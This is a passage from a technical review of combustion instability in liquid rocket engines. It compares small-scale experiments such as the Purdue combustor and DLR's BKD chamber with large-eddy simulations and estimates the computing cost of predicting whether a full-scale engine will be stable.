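Shortening the tube from 19.05 to 16.51 centimetres increased the amplitude about seventeenfold. The boundaries between stable and unstable operation were the same whichever way the inlet moved, so the result did not depend on the combustor's recent history.

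The growth rates were less repeatable than the amplitudes. At 10.16 centimetres, a wave would grow about 24-fold in 10 milliseconds at the higher measured rate but sixfold at the lower one. This spread limits how precisely the data can test linear theory. The fastest growth also did not lead to the largest oscillation.

Earlier firings with kerosene showed the opposite trend. With the same type of inlet, the longest tube was the least stable with kerosene and the most stable with methane, so an engineer who ranked the tubes using one fuel would have chosen the worst one for the other.

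Two recent, related patent applications extend the idea of changing a chamber's resonance during a firing. *Rocket Injector Subscale Stability Assessment with Telescoping Throat or Moveable Injector Plate* (2025) describes a small chamber whose length changes continuously, exposing the same injectors to a range of frequencies. *Rocket Injector Subscale Stability Assessment with Telescoping Piston*, by Graham, Lamont and Sisco, uses a moving piston. Such a chamber could reach the frequencies of a much wider engine, but mainly with waves that run along its length.

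### Many injectors and transverse waves

BKD, which has 42 coaxial injectors, uses the same propellants, pressure and injector size as a full hydrogen engine, but its oscillations have a much higher frequency. In one series of firings, operators slowly warmed the hydrogen while holding the propellant flows constant. In *Large-Eddy Simulations of a sub-scale liquid rocket combustor*, Schmitt, Staffelbach and colleagues compare two points from these firings. The first tangential mode was quiet with hydrogen at 58 kelvin and strongly excited at 132 kelvin. Their simulation reversed the two results, which makes the pair a demanding test for a computer model.

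The result was also a surprise to engineers, because NASA's firings in the 1960s had associated instability with cold hydrogen. Later work at DLR traced BKD's oscillation largely to its oxygen injectors. According to *Impact of shear-coaxial injector hydrodynamics on high-frequency combustion instabilities*, it needs two conditions:

- The second lengthwise resonance of the oxygen injectors matches the chamber's first tangential mode.
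- Oxygen crosses the small orifice at the injector inlet in 0.2 to 0.4 of a cycle.

The second condition suggests that the orifice whistles, as a gap can when air blows across it. Brokof, Guzmán-Iñigo and colleagues (2023), in *Injection-coupling instabilities in the BKD combustor*, investigated whether the injectors oscillate by themselves and drive the oscillations in the chamber. Hydrogen temperature would still matter, because it shifts the chamber's resonance. *Experimental Investigation of Injection-Coupled High-Frequency …* reports that temperature and mixture ratio strongly affect the resonant frequencies, while chamber pressure has little effect. The largest oscillations it reports were 43 percent of the chamber pressure from peak to trough.

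This mechanism could occur in a full engine, but not necessarily at the same operating point or in the same mode. A chamber five times as wide as BKD's, with the same injectors, would have its first tangential mode at about 2,000 hertz, far below the injectors' resonance near 10,000 hertz. The injectors would be unlikely to drive that mode in the same way, though they might drive a higher one.

Larger hardware has shown signs of similar coupling. *Combustion instability coupling with feed system acoustics* describes a Rocketdyne methane and oxygen chamber, with about 178 kilonewtons of thrust, that oscillated at up to 14,000 hertz. At that frequency, sound in liquid oxygen has a wavelength of 5.8 centimetres, comparable to the length of an injection element, so the pressure varies considerably along the element. At 500 hertz, the wavelength would be 1.6 metres and the pressure would be nearly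 uniform along the element.

DLR has since found the same kind of coupling with another fuel. *Experimental Investigation of Self-Excited Combustion Instabilities in a LOX/LNG Rocket Combustor*, by Martin, Armbruster and colleagues, describes firings of a multi-injector chamber that burned oxygen and liquefied natural gas, which is mostly methane. The team attributed a tangential oscillation to the oxygen injectors, as in the hydrogen firings, but also saw a lengthwise oscillation of a different type.

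Reusable methane engines may have to throttle down so far that the chamber pressure falls below the critical point, where surface tension matters again and the low-pressure method used for the RD-170 is no longer justified. *Simulations of longitudinal combustion instabilities in a LOX-CH4 Liquid Rocket Engine* (Pelenghi, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) compares simulations under these conditions with stable and unstable firings of BKN, a DLR chamber with one injector.

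### The Purdue plan to predict a full engine

Yu and colleagues wanted to combine small experiments, detailed simulation and fast engineering calculations to predict the stability of a full-scale engine before it was fired. Researchers would first choose a likely mechanism and build a small experiment to test it. They would then simulate the experiment, extract the flame's response and put it into a linear acoustic model, which runs fast enough to cover many designs and operating conditions.

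They demonstrated the method on two versions of a single-injector chamber, with different heights for the step where the injector opened into the chamber. They varied the step because they suspected that eddies shed from it drove the oscillation. The simulation gave the strength and delay of the heat release at each position along the chamber, and the linear model turned these into growth rates.

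| Chamber | Growth rate without flame response (per second) | Growth rate with flame response × 1.8 (per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller step | −962 | +145 |
| Larger step | −710 | +84 |

The calculation correctly predicted that the chamber with the smaller step would be less stable. But the researchers had to multiply the simulated flame response by 1.8 to get growth rates comparable to the measured ones. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the response, the uncorrected growth rates would have been about −350 and −270 per second, and the method would have predicted that both unstable chambers were stable.

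An engineer could use the same correction for a full engine only if there were a reason to expect it to stay at 1.8. Yu and colleagues tested it only on lengthwise waves from one injector, whereas a full engine has tangential waves and neighbouring flames. They also considered it unrealistic to expect accurate amplitudes or growth rates from the simulation, and mainly checked whether it reproduced trends.

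*Detailed Measurement of ORSC Main Chamber Injector Dynamics* continued Purdue's work on linking experiment and simulation. It describes an injector experiment whose boundary conditions closely matched those of simulations. In these firings, a bevelled injector face damped pressure fluctuations near the chamber's lengthwise resonant frequencies. The work improved the data for one injector but did not produce the full-engine prediction that Yu and colleagues had proposed.

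### Forecasts and firings

A blind prediction is the strictest test of any such method, because nobody can adjust the calculation after seeing the result. Yu and colleagues did not make one for a full engine, and predictions that other programmes made in advance have a mixed record even on small hardware. *Measurement and analysis of an unstable model rocket combustor* describes an earlier Purdue experiment in which researchers predicted perfect coupling at the chamber's second lengthwise mode, but the chamber became unstable at the first.

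In November 1962, David Harrje of Princeton told the F-1 committee that his group had successfully predicted the acoustic behaviour of a Purdue test engine. Rocketdyne's account gives no figures, so the difficulty of that prediction is unclear. Harrje also said that baffles would definitely eliminate the tangential mode, and doubted that this mode was the F-1's problem. Princeton's small engine, with 12 interchangeable injector units, had been stable with baffles, but the F-1's baffled injectors still went unstable in the first tangential mode.

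Rocketdyne's calculation for stopping the F-1's surges was more specific, but the test of it was inconclusive. None of these forecasts was a blind, quantitative prediction of stability that a full-scale firing then confirmed.

Small experiments have been more reliable for identifying mechanisms and suggesting design changes than for predicting the growth rate and damp time of a full engine. The Princeton experiments correctly suggested that injecting fuel more slowly would help the F-1, and DLR's firings identified an injector resonance that designers can check for in other engines. The detailed pressure records can also be used to test simulations. But a full engine's growth rate and damp time depend on its own losses, frequencies and interactions between flames, which are different in a small chamber.

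Even a fix that worked on another large engine may not transfer. Rocketdyne based its first F-1 injectors on the E-1, an engine with about a fifth of the F-1's thrust, and they were often unstable. A sloping ring had cured instability in the E-1, but on the F-1 it worked only together with a baffle. In both F-1 firings with the ring but no baffle, the oscillation sustained itself. Rocketdyne eventually rejected the ring for the F-1.

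## Large-eddy simulation: how it works and what it has reproduced

A simulation avoids the scaling conflicts of small experiments because it can represent a full-size chamber with every injector at the real pressure. In large-eddy simulation (LES), engineers also don't have to supply a combustion delay, the time between a rise in pressure and the extra burning that follows. The delay results from the flow, which the computer calculates forward in time.

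Researchers have mostly used LES to reproduce firings whose results they already knew. To predict a firing, they would have to fix the geometry, mesh and models and state the result before the test. Engineers have little reason to trust LES if it fails on known firings, but even if it reproduces them, it may still fail on a new engine.

### What the computer solves

Urbano and colleagues used this method to simulate BKD, the 42-injector chamber at Lampoldshausen. Their model covered the domes that distribute the propellants, the injectors, the chamber and the nozzle. Hydrogen enters each injector through a ring-shaped gap 0.25 millimetres wide, and a lip 0.2 millimetres thick separates it from the oxygen. They divided the model into 70 million cells, with the smallest near the injectors and larger ones beyond the first quarter of the chamber. Even so, only five cells spanned the hydrogen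 gap at its narrowest.

Turbulence contains eddies far smaller than these cells. Guo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy*, estimate that computing every scale of motion behind a single injector would take about a trillion cells and millions of time steps. LES avoids this by averaging the laws of motion over a region about the size of a cell. Sharma, De and Kumar (2025), in *Impact of Fuel Injection Temperature Dynamics on the Stability of Liquid Oxygen-Methane*, write out the averaged equations for a methane chamber. The one for momentum is

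∂(ρ⟨uᵢ⟩)/∂t + ∂(ρ⟨uᵢ⟩⟨uⱼ⟩)/∂xⱼ = −∂p/∂xᵢ + ∂σᵢⱼ/∂xⱼ − ∂τᵢⱼ/∂xⱼ

The pointed brackets mark a local average weighted by density, i and j stand for the three directions in space, and each term containing j is summed over all three. On the left is the change in the gas's momentum, including what the flow carries from place to place. On the right are the pressure p, ordinary viscous friction σ, and a term τ for the momentum that unresolved eddies carry:

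τᵢⱼ = ρ(⟨uᵢuⱼ⟩ − ⟨uᵢ⟩⟨uⱼ⟩)

This term exists because the average of a product differs from the product of the averages. Suppose half the gas in a cell moves at 90 metres per second and the other half at 110. The average speed is 100, and its square is 10,000, but the average of the squares is 10,100. The computer stores only the average speed, so a model has to supply the missing 100.

Most models treat the small eddies as extra viscosity. Apart from a part that acts like pressure, they set τ = −2μₜS, where S is the rate at which the computed flow deforms the gas. In the version that Sharma and colleagues use,

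μₜ = ρ(CΔ)²|S|

where Δ is roughly the cell width. The code works out the number C during the run from the smallest eddies it can resolve. Urbano and colleagues used a different formula for μₜ, but the idea is the same. For the same S, doubling the cell width quadruples the extra viscosity, so a coarse mesh can damp motion that would survive in the real chamber.

### Burning and high-pressure oxygen

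Flames are also thinner than the cells. For hydrogen, Urbano and colleagues assumed that reactions are infinitely fast, so the propellants burn as soon as they mix. The composition of the gas then depends on its mixture fraction, the share of the local mass that came from the fuel.

The code tracks both the average mixture fraction in each cell and how much it varies within the cell, because the same average could describe hydrogen and oxygen that have mixed and burned or that lie cold side by side. It assumes a standard mathematical shape for the variation and looks up the composition in a table that the team calculated beforehand, covering hydrogen, oxygen, water and the fragment OH. The calculated heat release therefore depends on a model of mixing inside the cells.

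The fast-chemistry assumption also keeps the flame attached to the injector lip. That is reasonable for hydrogen, but a methane flame can go out locally and relight. Sharma and colleagues therefore added a variable for how far combustion has progressed and built their table from a chemical scheme of 23 substances and 51 reactions.

Oxygen needs special treatment too. It enters BKD at about 111 kelvin, where the ideal gas law would give it a density of about 280 kilograms per cubic metre at 80 bar. The real density is around 1,000. Urbano and colleagues used the Soave–Redlich–Kwong equation instead:

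p = RT/(v − b) − a/[v(v + b)]

Here R is the gas constant, T is the temperature, v is the volume per mole, b accounts for the space the molecules occupy and a for their attraction, which depends on temperature. With this equation, dense oxygen turns smoothly into gas, without drops or surface tension. This suits BKD, which runs well above oxygen's critical pressure of 50 bar. Pelenghi and colleagues used a model with more than one fluid phase for BKN, a single-injector methane chamber that ran below the critical pressure.

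### Boundaries, time steps and spectra

Urbano and colleagues set the flow rate and temperature of each propellant where it entered the domes. They set no conditions at the nozzle exit, because gas leaves it faster than sound and no disturbance can travel back. The calculation therefore produced the pressures in the chamber and the domes, and comparing them with the real values is a useful check. They also assumed that no heat passed through the walls and that gas slid along the chamber wall without friction, so the calculation could not show how quickly an oscillation would overheat the metal.

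Their code calculates each new state directly from the previous one, which works only if sound crosses no more than about one cell per step. With cells 0.05 millimetres wide and sound travelling at roughly 1,000 metres per second, a step can last at most about 50 nanoseconds. One cycle of BKD's 10,000-hertz wave takes about 2,000 steps. Starting from still gas at 300 kelvin, the simulation needed about 8 milliseconds of simulated time to settle into steady burning.

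To compare the simulation with a firing, the team recorded the computed pressure near the chamber wall, where the real sensors were, and separated both records into frequencies. The computed record was 6 milliseconds long, so it can only distinguish frequencies at least about 170 hertz apart. The measured frequencies are much more precise because that record lasted a second.

### BKD at two operating points

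Urbano and colleagues chose one operating point at which BKD had run smoothly and one at which it had oscillated. They knew both outcomes and which mode had appeared in the unstable firing.

| | Smooth point, computed | Smooth point, reference | Unstable point, computed | Unstable point, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber pressure (bar) | 66.3 | 70 | 74.5 | 80 |
| Oxygen dome pressure (bar) | 81 | 78 | 97 | 94 |
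| Hydrogen dome pressure (bar) | 150 | 100 | 143 | 103 |
| Main frequency (Hz) | 11,100 | 10,800 | 10,700 | 10,260 |
| Second frequency (Hz) | – | – | 21,400 | 20,500 |

The reference values are measurements, except for the chamber pressures, which the team calculated from the measured flows. The simulated chamber pressures are 5 to 7 percent too low because some oxygen left the nozzle unburned. The team attributed this to the coarse mesh, which left the propellants insufficiently mixed in the simulation.

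The mismatch in hydrogen pressure is more serious. At the unstable point, the pressure drop from the hydrogen dome to the chamber should have been about 23 bar, but the simulation gave 69 bar. A larger drop makes the hydrogen flow less sensitive to changes in chamber pressure. If the flow responded instantly and varied as the square root of the pressure drop, a 5-bar rise in chamber pressure would reduce it by about 12 percent in the real engine but by less than 4 percent in the simulated one.

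Urbano and colleagues argued that the mismatch did not matter for the first transverse mode. They left the hydrogen dome out of a separate acoustic calculation, and the mode kept its frequency and shape. This is good evidence about the frequency, but the calculation had no flame response, so it doesn't show that the flame would drive the wave equally hard with the correct hydrogen pressure.

Without an imposed disturbance, the simulated chamber was quiet at both operating points, with root-mean-square pressure fluctuations below 0.2 bar. The team suspected that the coarse mesh was damping the unstable case too strongly. They also noted that the real chamber had passed through several other operating points over about 20 seconds and was already oscillating by about 8 bar from peak to trough. This history can't fully explain the difference, because such an oscillation has an amplitude of about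 4 bar, and even a 5-bar wave died out in the simulation.

To start an oscillation, the team added a pressure pattern in the shape of the first transverse mode and let the flow evolve freely. At the smooth point, they tried amplitudes of 2.5, 5 and 8 bar, and all three waves faded. At the unstable point, waves of 2.5 and 5 bar faded, but one of 10 bar grew into a limit cycle with a root-mean-square pressure of 10.7 bar, which for a sine wave is about 30 bar from peak to trough. They compared the strength of this oscillation with that in the firing by using the two spectra, which looked very similar, but did not report a measured amplitude for the firing.

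They put the threshold at 11 percent of the chamber pressure, but the amplitudes they list place it only between 5 and 10 bar, or about 7 to 13 percent. They also never tried a 10-bar wave at the smooth point, so the simulation showed that that point could withstand 8 bar, about 12 percent of its pressure, but not that it was stable against every disturbance.

Doubling the initial wave from 5 to 10 bar raised the flame's average driving from 29 to 143 kilowatts, nearly a factor of five. A wave's energy quadruples when its amplitude doubles, so the team saw this as a possible sign of a nonlinear response. But they averaged over the first 3 milliseconds, when the smaller wave was fading and the larger one was growing, which would increase the ratio even without a nonlinear response.

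The first transverse mode was expected to appear, since the team had imposed its shape. The computed wave also continued into the oxygen injectors, with about one and a half wavelengths along their length, while the hydrogen side showed little oscillation. This is stronger evidence for the simulation, because DLR's firings had also linked the oscillation to the oxygen injectors.

The simulation also gave details that the firing could not, because BKD has no windows. The flames nearest the largest pressure swings did most of the driving, and 80 percent of the driving came from the first 4 centimetres of the chamber. *Study of flame response to transverse acoustic modes* examines the same kind of oscillation flame by flame. A designer could use such results to decide which injectors to change, provided the simulated flames respond as the real ones do.

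### BKD without an imposed wave

In 2017 Schmitt and colleagues tried to obtain the instability without an initial disturbance. They used the same basic code with about 300 million elements, and held the chamber walls at 500 kelvin instead of treating them as perfectly insulated. They had first simulated two single-injector flames from the French Mascotte rig, and the flame shapes agreed well with photographs.

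They then changed only the hydrogen temperature in BKD, from 58 kelvin, where the first transverse mode had been quiet in the firings, to 132 kelvin, where it had been strong. In the simulation, the colder case fluctuated by about 4 bar from peak to trough for 10 milliseconds, then became unstable and reached about 13 bar. The warmer case stayed below 3 bar throughout.

Because the team already knew the measured results, it could see that the simulation had reversed them. It suspected that the mesh was too coarse in the hydrogen gaps. Yet the simulated oscillation had the same main modes as the real one, with similar frequencies and amplitude. If the team had computed only the colder case and compared its spectrum with the warmer firing, the simulation would have seemed successful. The accurate Mascotte flame shapes had not guaranteed a correct stability prediction either.

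Later work has reproduced unstable cases better. *REST HF-9 test case* (Schmitt and Staffelbach, 2022) simulated a BKD firing known to be unstable and obtained the measured first transverse mode, strongly coupled to the oxygen injectors. The result depended heavily on the mesh. A coarser mesh barely changed the average flow but could completely change how the oscillation grew and where it settled.

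Japan's space agency, JAXA, has simulated BKD with its own code on about a billion computational points. JAXA's *Combustion analysis technology* (2024) describes a first run of about 2 milliseconds, long enough for the chamber pressure to settle. The following year, JAXA reported a 10-millisecond run that captured the first transverse mode and other major chamber modes. *Liquid Rocket Engine Combustor Simulations by Flamelet-Based Model and Flux-Reconstruction Method* (Haga, 2024) reports that the pressure and spectrum agreed "fairly well" with the experiment at the higher hydrogen temperature. The experimental outcome was already known in this case too. Agreement at that temperature doesn't show whether the code would also predict stable combustion at the lower one, where the 2017 simulations failed.

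In simpler hardware, LES can produce a transverse instability without an imposed wave. Matsuyama, Yoshida and Tachibana (2017) simulated a single-injector combustor at atmospheric pressure and reproduced a spontaneous first tangential mode at about 1,000 hertz, with a frequency and amplitude consistent with the experiment. The flow was much easier to compute than BKD's because it had one flame instead of 42 and oscillated at a tenth of the frequency.

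### The LE-X, a full-scale chamber

JAXA has also tried to simulate the full-scale chamber of the LE-X, a Japanese hydrogen and oxygen engine with 528 injectors of three different lengths. According to JAXA's *Large-eddy simulation of a full-scale liquid rocket engine combustor*, the team built one mesh for each injector length, copied the meshes into position and overlapped them with a mesh of the chamber. The combined mesh had 5.9 billion computational points.

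The team planned to use half of JAXA's main supercomputer for two weeks, which would have covered about 3.5 milliseconds of engine time. To save time, it started from a flame it had computed for a single injector and copied to all 528. After about 30,000 steps, or 0.09 milliseconds, the pressure and temperature near the injector exits reached impossible values and the calculation failed. Smoothing the flow and restarting didn't help.

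The pieces had run for about a millisecond when the team tested them separately. The team suspected that the injector meshes were too coarse or of poor quality, and that neighbouring flames had disturbed each other. One difficulty is that liquid oxygen is several hundred times denser than the burned gas beside it, so a small numerical error at the boundary can produce a negative pressure or another impossible state.

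For the next attempt, JAXA added a correction that kept the local entropy within physical limits, and reduced the mesh to 2.6 billion points. This time the simulation covered about 3.8 milliseconds. Some pressure waves rotated around the injector face and others reflected between the centre and the wall. As the rotating waves passed the injectors, they travelled up the oxygen tubes. A simulation of a single injector or a narrow wedge of the chamber could not have shown this interaction.

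However, the pressure swings were unrealistically large, and they disturbed the propellant flow so much that the simulation could not reproduce stable burning. The team had left out the resonators that absorb sound in the real LE-X chamber. Copying a single flame 528 times had also created large pressure waves at the start, which may not have had time to fade. The simulation therefore can't show whether the chamber would have been unstable without its resonators.

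The simulation used the operating conditions of an existing LE-X test but failed to reproduce that test. The team said it still needed to compare its results quantitatively with measurements. In December 2024, Haga still described the full-chamber results as preliminary.

### The Purdue combustor

Purdue's sliding-tube combustor is much easier to simulate because it has one injector and a wave that runs along the chamber. In *Investigation of injector-coupled combustion dynamics in a methane-oxygen combustor*, Sharma, De and Kumar (2024) simulated it with a 12-centimetre oxidizer tube, close to the length at which the real combustor had oscillated most strongly in measurements made more than a decade earlier. They used 7 million cells and included the slotted oxidizer inlet and all 36 fuel holes.

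The simulated combustor began oscillating without an imposed disturbance. Its pressure varied by 5 bar from peak to trough, about 30 percent of the average, and broadly matched the measured trace, though the highest pressures were too low. The frequency was 1,520 hertz, compared with about 1,400 in the experiment. Sharma and colleagues attribute the higher frequency to neglecting heat loss and assuming complete combustion, both of which make the simulated gas too hot. Frequency rises in proportion to sound speed, which varies with the square root of temperature, so if temperature were the only cause, the gas would have to be about 18 percent too hot.

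In the simulation, each returning pressure wave briefly blocked the flow of both propellants. The methane flow recovered first, and methane collected behind the step at the chamber entrance, where it burned suddenly when the next wave arrived. Sharma and colleagues argue that the oscillation was so strong because the tube and the chamber resonated at the same frequency. The lowest resonance of a tube closed at one end is c/(4L). With a sound speed c of 730 metres per second and a length L of 0.12 metres, this gives 1,520 hertz, which matches the simulated chamber's frequency. But it is about 9 percent above the real chamber's measured frequency, so the tube and chamber may not have matched as well in the experiment.

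Other groups have simulated the same combustor with different models. Several of the studies that Sharma and colleagues review gave amplitudes that were too low or frequencies that were too high. One study found that detailed chemistry gave an accurate amplitude even though the calculation assumed the flow was the same all the way around the axis. All these groups could compare their results with published data, so the studies are more useful for choosing between models than for judging how well LES would predict an unfamiliar chamber.

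In 2024–25, JAXA simulated the combustor beyond the measured conditions, at ten oxidizer temperatures between 700 and 1,300 kelvin. The real rig supplied oxidizer at about 1,030 kelvin. Strong oscillations appeared from 720 to 1,200 kelvin but died away at 700 and 1,300.

The team explained this by comparing the period of the chamber's lowest lengthwise mode with the time a wave takes to travel through the oxidizer tube plus the time the propellants take to mix and react. When this sum was about one period, the fresh heat arrived in step with the next pressure rise. At 700 and 1,300 kelvin the sum was longer than the period, so the heat arrived late. JAXA reports no firings at these two temperatures, so the results there are forecasts that an experiment could test.

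### Cold methane

In a 2025 study, Sharma and colleagues made a similar forecast for a seven-injector methane-oxygen chamber at about 62 bar, using 6.5 million cells. They first tested their method on a Mascotte flame and the Purdue combustor. They then changed only the methane temperature, keeping both propellant flows constant.

The pressure fluctuations stayed small with methane at 233, 225, 221 and 219 kelvin, but at 217, 210 and 200 kelvin a strong lengthwise oscillation appeared at about 4,300 hertz. With the coldest methane, it reached about 15 bar from peak to trough, nearly a quarter of the chamber pressure. Sharma and colleagues think this happened because cold methane is denser and so enters more slowly for the same mass flow. It mixed less readily with the oxygen and accumulated near the injectors, and passing pressure waves periodically interrupted its flow.

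The simulation at 200 kelvin stayed quiet for about 31 milliseconds, or more than 130 cycles, before the oscillation grew. A team that stopped after 100 cycles would have concluded that the chamber was stable. JAXA's longest BKD run covered about 100 cycles of the first transverse mode.

Sharma and colleagues cite firings in which a Chinese methane engine with about 600 kilonewtons of thrust became unstable when the methane was colder than about 220 kelvin. The agreement is striking, but they knew this limit when they published, and they had simulated a different chamber. According to their explanation, the limit depends on how fast the methane moves relative to the oxygen, so it should change with the size of the injector passages. Firing the seven-injector chamber they simulated would be a better test.

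Pelenghi and colleagues already knew the outcomes of the BKN firings they simulated, and presented the comparison as a way to learn how accurate their models were and where they failed.

### Exascale machines and graphics processors

Guo and colleagues have since simulated a methane and oxygen flame with 618 billion cells on China's Sunway supercomputer, almost 9,000 times as many cells as Urbano and colleagues used for BKD. Their code, DeepFlame, uses neural networks to replace the slow calculations of chemical reactions and high-pressure fluid properties. It ran at exascale speed, performing more than a billion billion operations per second.

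Guo and colleagues say that this makes it practical to simulate an engine with more than 100 methane injectors. However, their largest runs used a standard test problem in which a regular pattern of eddies breaks down into turbulence. They also tried their method of dividing up the work on a 16-billion-cell mesh of a real rocket system. These results demonstrate the code's speed and capacity, but not whether it would correctly predict that a stable engine is stable.

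JAXA is moving its own code to graphics processors because conventional supercomputers are becoming inadequate for simulating rocket chambers. Its 2025–26 report describes a single-injector simulation with 20 million points, which took 2.25 hours on 64 processors to cover 0.75 milliseconds. Another simulation that year, of a small burner at Pennsylvania State University, produced a lengthwise mode at 2,500 hertz and a radial mode at 50,000 hertz. These frequencies agreed with other groups' simulations, which is weaker evidence than agreement with measurements because similar codes can share the same errors. The report describes no new simulation of the full LE-X chamber.

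### Why knowing the answer matters

Every LES involves choices that physics doesn't fully determine, such as the mesh, the combustion model, the length of the run and the size of any initial disturbance. Suppose a team could justify three meshes and two combustion models, and each of the six combinations had an independent, even chance of correctly classifying a firing as stable or unstable. There would be a 98 percent chance that at least one was right. This can affect the published record even if nobody cheats, because researchers have more reason to look for a mistake when they get the wrong answer than when they get the right one.

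Acoustic theory can estimate an instability's frequencies without any knowledge of the flame's response, so matching them is a poor test of whether a simulation can predict instability. Predicting which of two similar conditions will oscillate is much harder. Schmitt and colleagues tried to do this with BKD and published a wrong answer even though they already knew the correct one, so their result can't be explained by tuning the simulation to match it.

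The most useful forecasts are those that a firing could clearly contradict. JAXA's simulations imply that the Purdue combustor should be stable with oxidizer at 700 kelvin and unstable at 720. Sharma and colleagues' simulations imply that their methane chamber should change from stable to unstable between 219 and 217 kelvin. Few experimenters could control a hot gas precisely enough to check the 20-kelvin boundary, let alone the 2-kelvin one, but they could test whether each chamber's stability changes near the forecast temperature.

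## Why simulation still falls short of prediction

Researchers can already forecast the stability of chambers with one or seven injectors, but a full engine has hundreds. Forecasting for a full engine would require enough computing time, accurate physical data, and an engine far enough from the edge of instability that small errors don't change the answer. Faster computers mostly meet the first requirement and part of the second, but they help much less when an engine is close to the edge.

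### What one simulation costs

A processor-hour is one processor core running for an hour. Urbano and colleagues used 100,000 processor-hours for each simulated millisecond of BKD, on a mesh of 70 million cells. They estimated that an accurate simulation would need more than 500 million cells and about a million processor-hours per millisecond.

Estimates for whole engines are much higher. *Component-Based Reduced-Order Modeling Framework for Rocket Combustion Dynamics in Multi-Injector Configurations* (Gatza and Huang, 2026) estimates that a coarse simulation of an engine with dozens of injectors would take more than 10 million processor-hours, and a fine one more than a billion. Its estimate for a full-scale engine with hundreds of injectors is more than 10 billion.

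Gatza and Huang cite Urbano and colleagues for the two smaller figures but don't give the length of the run. At the rates for BKD, 10 million hours would be enough to simulate 100 milliseconds on the coarse mesh, and a billion hours would be enough for one second on the fine mesh. Gatza and Huang may therefore be assuming a finer mesh than the one Urbano and colleagues proposed.

Computing time rises steeply as cells get smaller. Halving the cell width gives eight times as many cells. It also doubles the number of time steps, because in most of these codes sound can cross only about one cell per step. Computing time therefore rises 16-fold. *Bi-fidelity Interpolative Decomposition for Multimodal Data* (2025) reports run times for simulations of a small laser-ignited rocket combustor. A run took about 8 hours of graphics-processor time with 2 million cells and 128 hours with 15 million. That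 is a 16-fold increase, close to the 15-fold increase that the same rule predicts for these cell counts.

JAXA's full-scale simulation of the LE-X engine used 46,080 cores for 336 hours, or about 15 million processor-hours, to cover 3.8 milliseconds. At that rate, simulating 100 milliseconds would take about 410 million processor-hours.

| Calculation | Cells or points | Simulated time | Processor-hours |
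|---|---|---|---|
| BKD, coarse mesh | 70 million | 1 ms | 100,000 |
| BKD, fine mesh (estimate) | over 500 million | 1 ms | 1 million |
| Small engine, coarse (Gatza and Huang) | not stated | not stated | over 10 million |
| Small engine, fine (Gatza and Huang) | not stated | not stated | over 1 billion |
| Full engine (Gatza and Huang) | not stated | not stated | over 10 billion |
| LE-X, as run | 2.6 billion | 3.8 ms | 15 million |
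| LE-X, extended | 2.6 billion | 100 ms | 410 million |

A simulated run of 100 milliseconds is a reasonable length. The F-1 was allowed 45 milliseconds to recover from a bomb, and one of the simulated methane chambers ran for 31 milliseconds before it began to oscillate.

Ten billion hours is about 25 times the computing time of the extended LE-X run. By the 16-fold rule, that is enough to make the cells 2.2 times narrower, which gives about 29 billion points. JAXA says a full-scale simulation needs billions to tens of billions of points, so Gatza and Huang's figure is plausible for a fine simulation of a full engine but much too high for a coarse one.

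### Fourteen months per design, and how fast that could fall

A million processor cores would take 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, to deliver 10 billion processor-hours. A design team can't wait that long to find out whether one injector works.

If the time steps in JAXA's recent single-injector run were as long as those in the LE-X run, each of its 64 graphics processors did the work of about 160 of the older cores. At that rate, a simulation that needs ten billion processor-hours on the older cores would need about 60 million graphics-processor hours, and 10,000 of these chips would finish it in about eight and a half months. At an assumed price of $2 per graphics-processor hour, that one run would cost about $120 million. The whole effort to cure the F-1's instability cost $30–40 million in the 1960s, or very roughly $300 million today.

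Simulation on the coarser LE-X mesh is already feasible. On the same assumptions, simulating 100 milliseconds would take about ten days on 10,000 graphics processors and cost about $5 million.

Better algorithms could lower these figures. In *Simulating many-engine spacecraft*, Wilfong, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated rocket exhaust with a new treatment of shock waves that made their code about four times faster. On a current Nvidia chip, the code took 5.4 nanoseconds per cell per step. At that speed, 10,000 chips could simulate 100 milliseconds on the 29-billion-point mesh in about a week. But the code treated the exhaust as an ideal gas and left out chemical reactions, so simulating an engine would probably take longer.

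Simulating detailed chemistry takes much more computation. Guo and colleagues simulated a methane engine with 127 injectors on about 21 billion cells, but for only 100 time steps. At the 10-nanosecond step used in their benchmark, the run would cover one microsecond, or 0.5 percent of a cycle at 5,000 hertz. Judging from the sizes of their neural networks, each cell needs about 45 million arithmetic operations per step. At the speed their code reached on a mesh of similar size, simulating 100 milliseconds would take about seven months on nearly all of China's Sunway supercomputer.

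One run also can't establish stability. Three values each of chamber pressure, mixture ratio and fuel temperature give 27 operating conditions, and testing three initial disturbances at each would take 81 runs. The next table assumes that the computing power available to a project doubles every two years.

| Computing power | One fine run | 81 runs, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million processor cores | 14 months | 92 years |
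| 10,000 graphics processors today | 8.5 months | 57 years |
| 32 times more (10 years) | 8 days | 1.8 years |
| 1,000 times more (20 years) | 6 hours | 3 weeks |

The last row is optimistic for a single run. Each step depends on the one before, so extra processors can speed up the work within a step but can't run steps at the same time. To finish in 6 hours, the computer would have to complete each step in about 0.6 milliseconds, including all communication between processors. When Guo and colleagues used 32 times as many nodes on a fixed problem, their code ran only about 13 times faster. Extra processors would be more useful for running many operating conditions at once.

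Faster computers also improve the level of detail only slowly. A computer 32 times faster can reduce the cell width by a factor of only 2.4 in the same run time. That would put about 12 cells across BKD's narrow hydrogen gap instead of five.

The computing power that simulation requires is therefore a serious obstacle today, but probably a temporary one. If it were the only obstacle, engineers could expect to predict the stability of full engines within a decade or two.

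### Physics that a finer mesh does not supply

A finer mesh removes errors that come from averaging over small eddies, but not those caused by a wrong reaction rate or an unmeasured wall temperature.

Liquid propellants break up into drops too small for a simulation of a full chamber to resolve. In the F-1, drops larger than about 70 micrometres would have shattered near the injector. Following a 70-micrometre drop with ten cells across it requires cells 7 micrometres wide. Filling the first 25 centimetres of the chamber with them would take about 570 trillion cells, nearly six times as many as in Wilfong and colleagues' largest calculation. Even that mesh would be too coarse in places, because the drops break into still smaller ones. To simulate a full chamber, engineers therefore have to rely on approximate rules for how drops break up, and they need measurements from a firing chamber to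 check those rules.

This matters less for engines that run above the critical pressure of their propellants. Sharma and colleagues reviewed the evidence for oxygen and methane and concluded that treating them as a single dense fluid is good enough, although some liquid may separate near the cold oxygen. They cite French experiments that showed no sharp, droplet-like boundary even at 90 percent of oxygen's critical pressure. Kerosene is harder because it enters engines far below its critical temperature.

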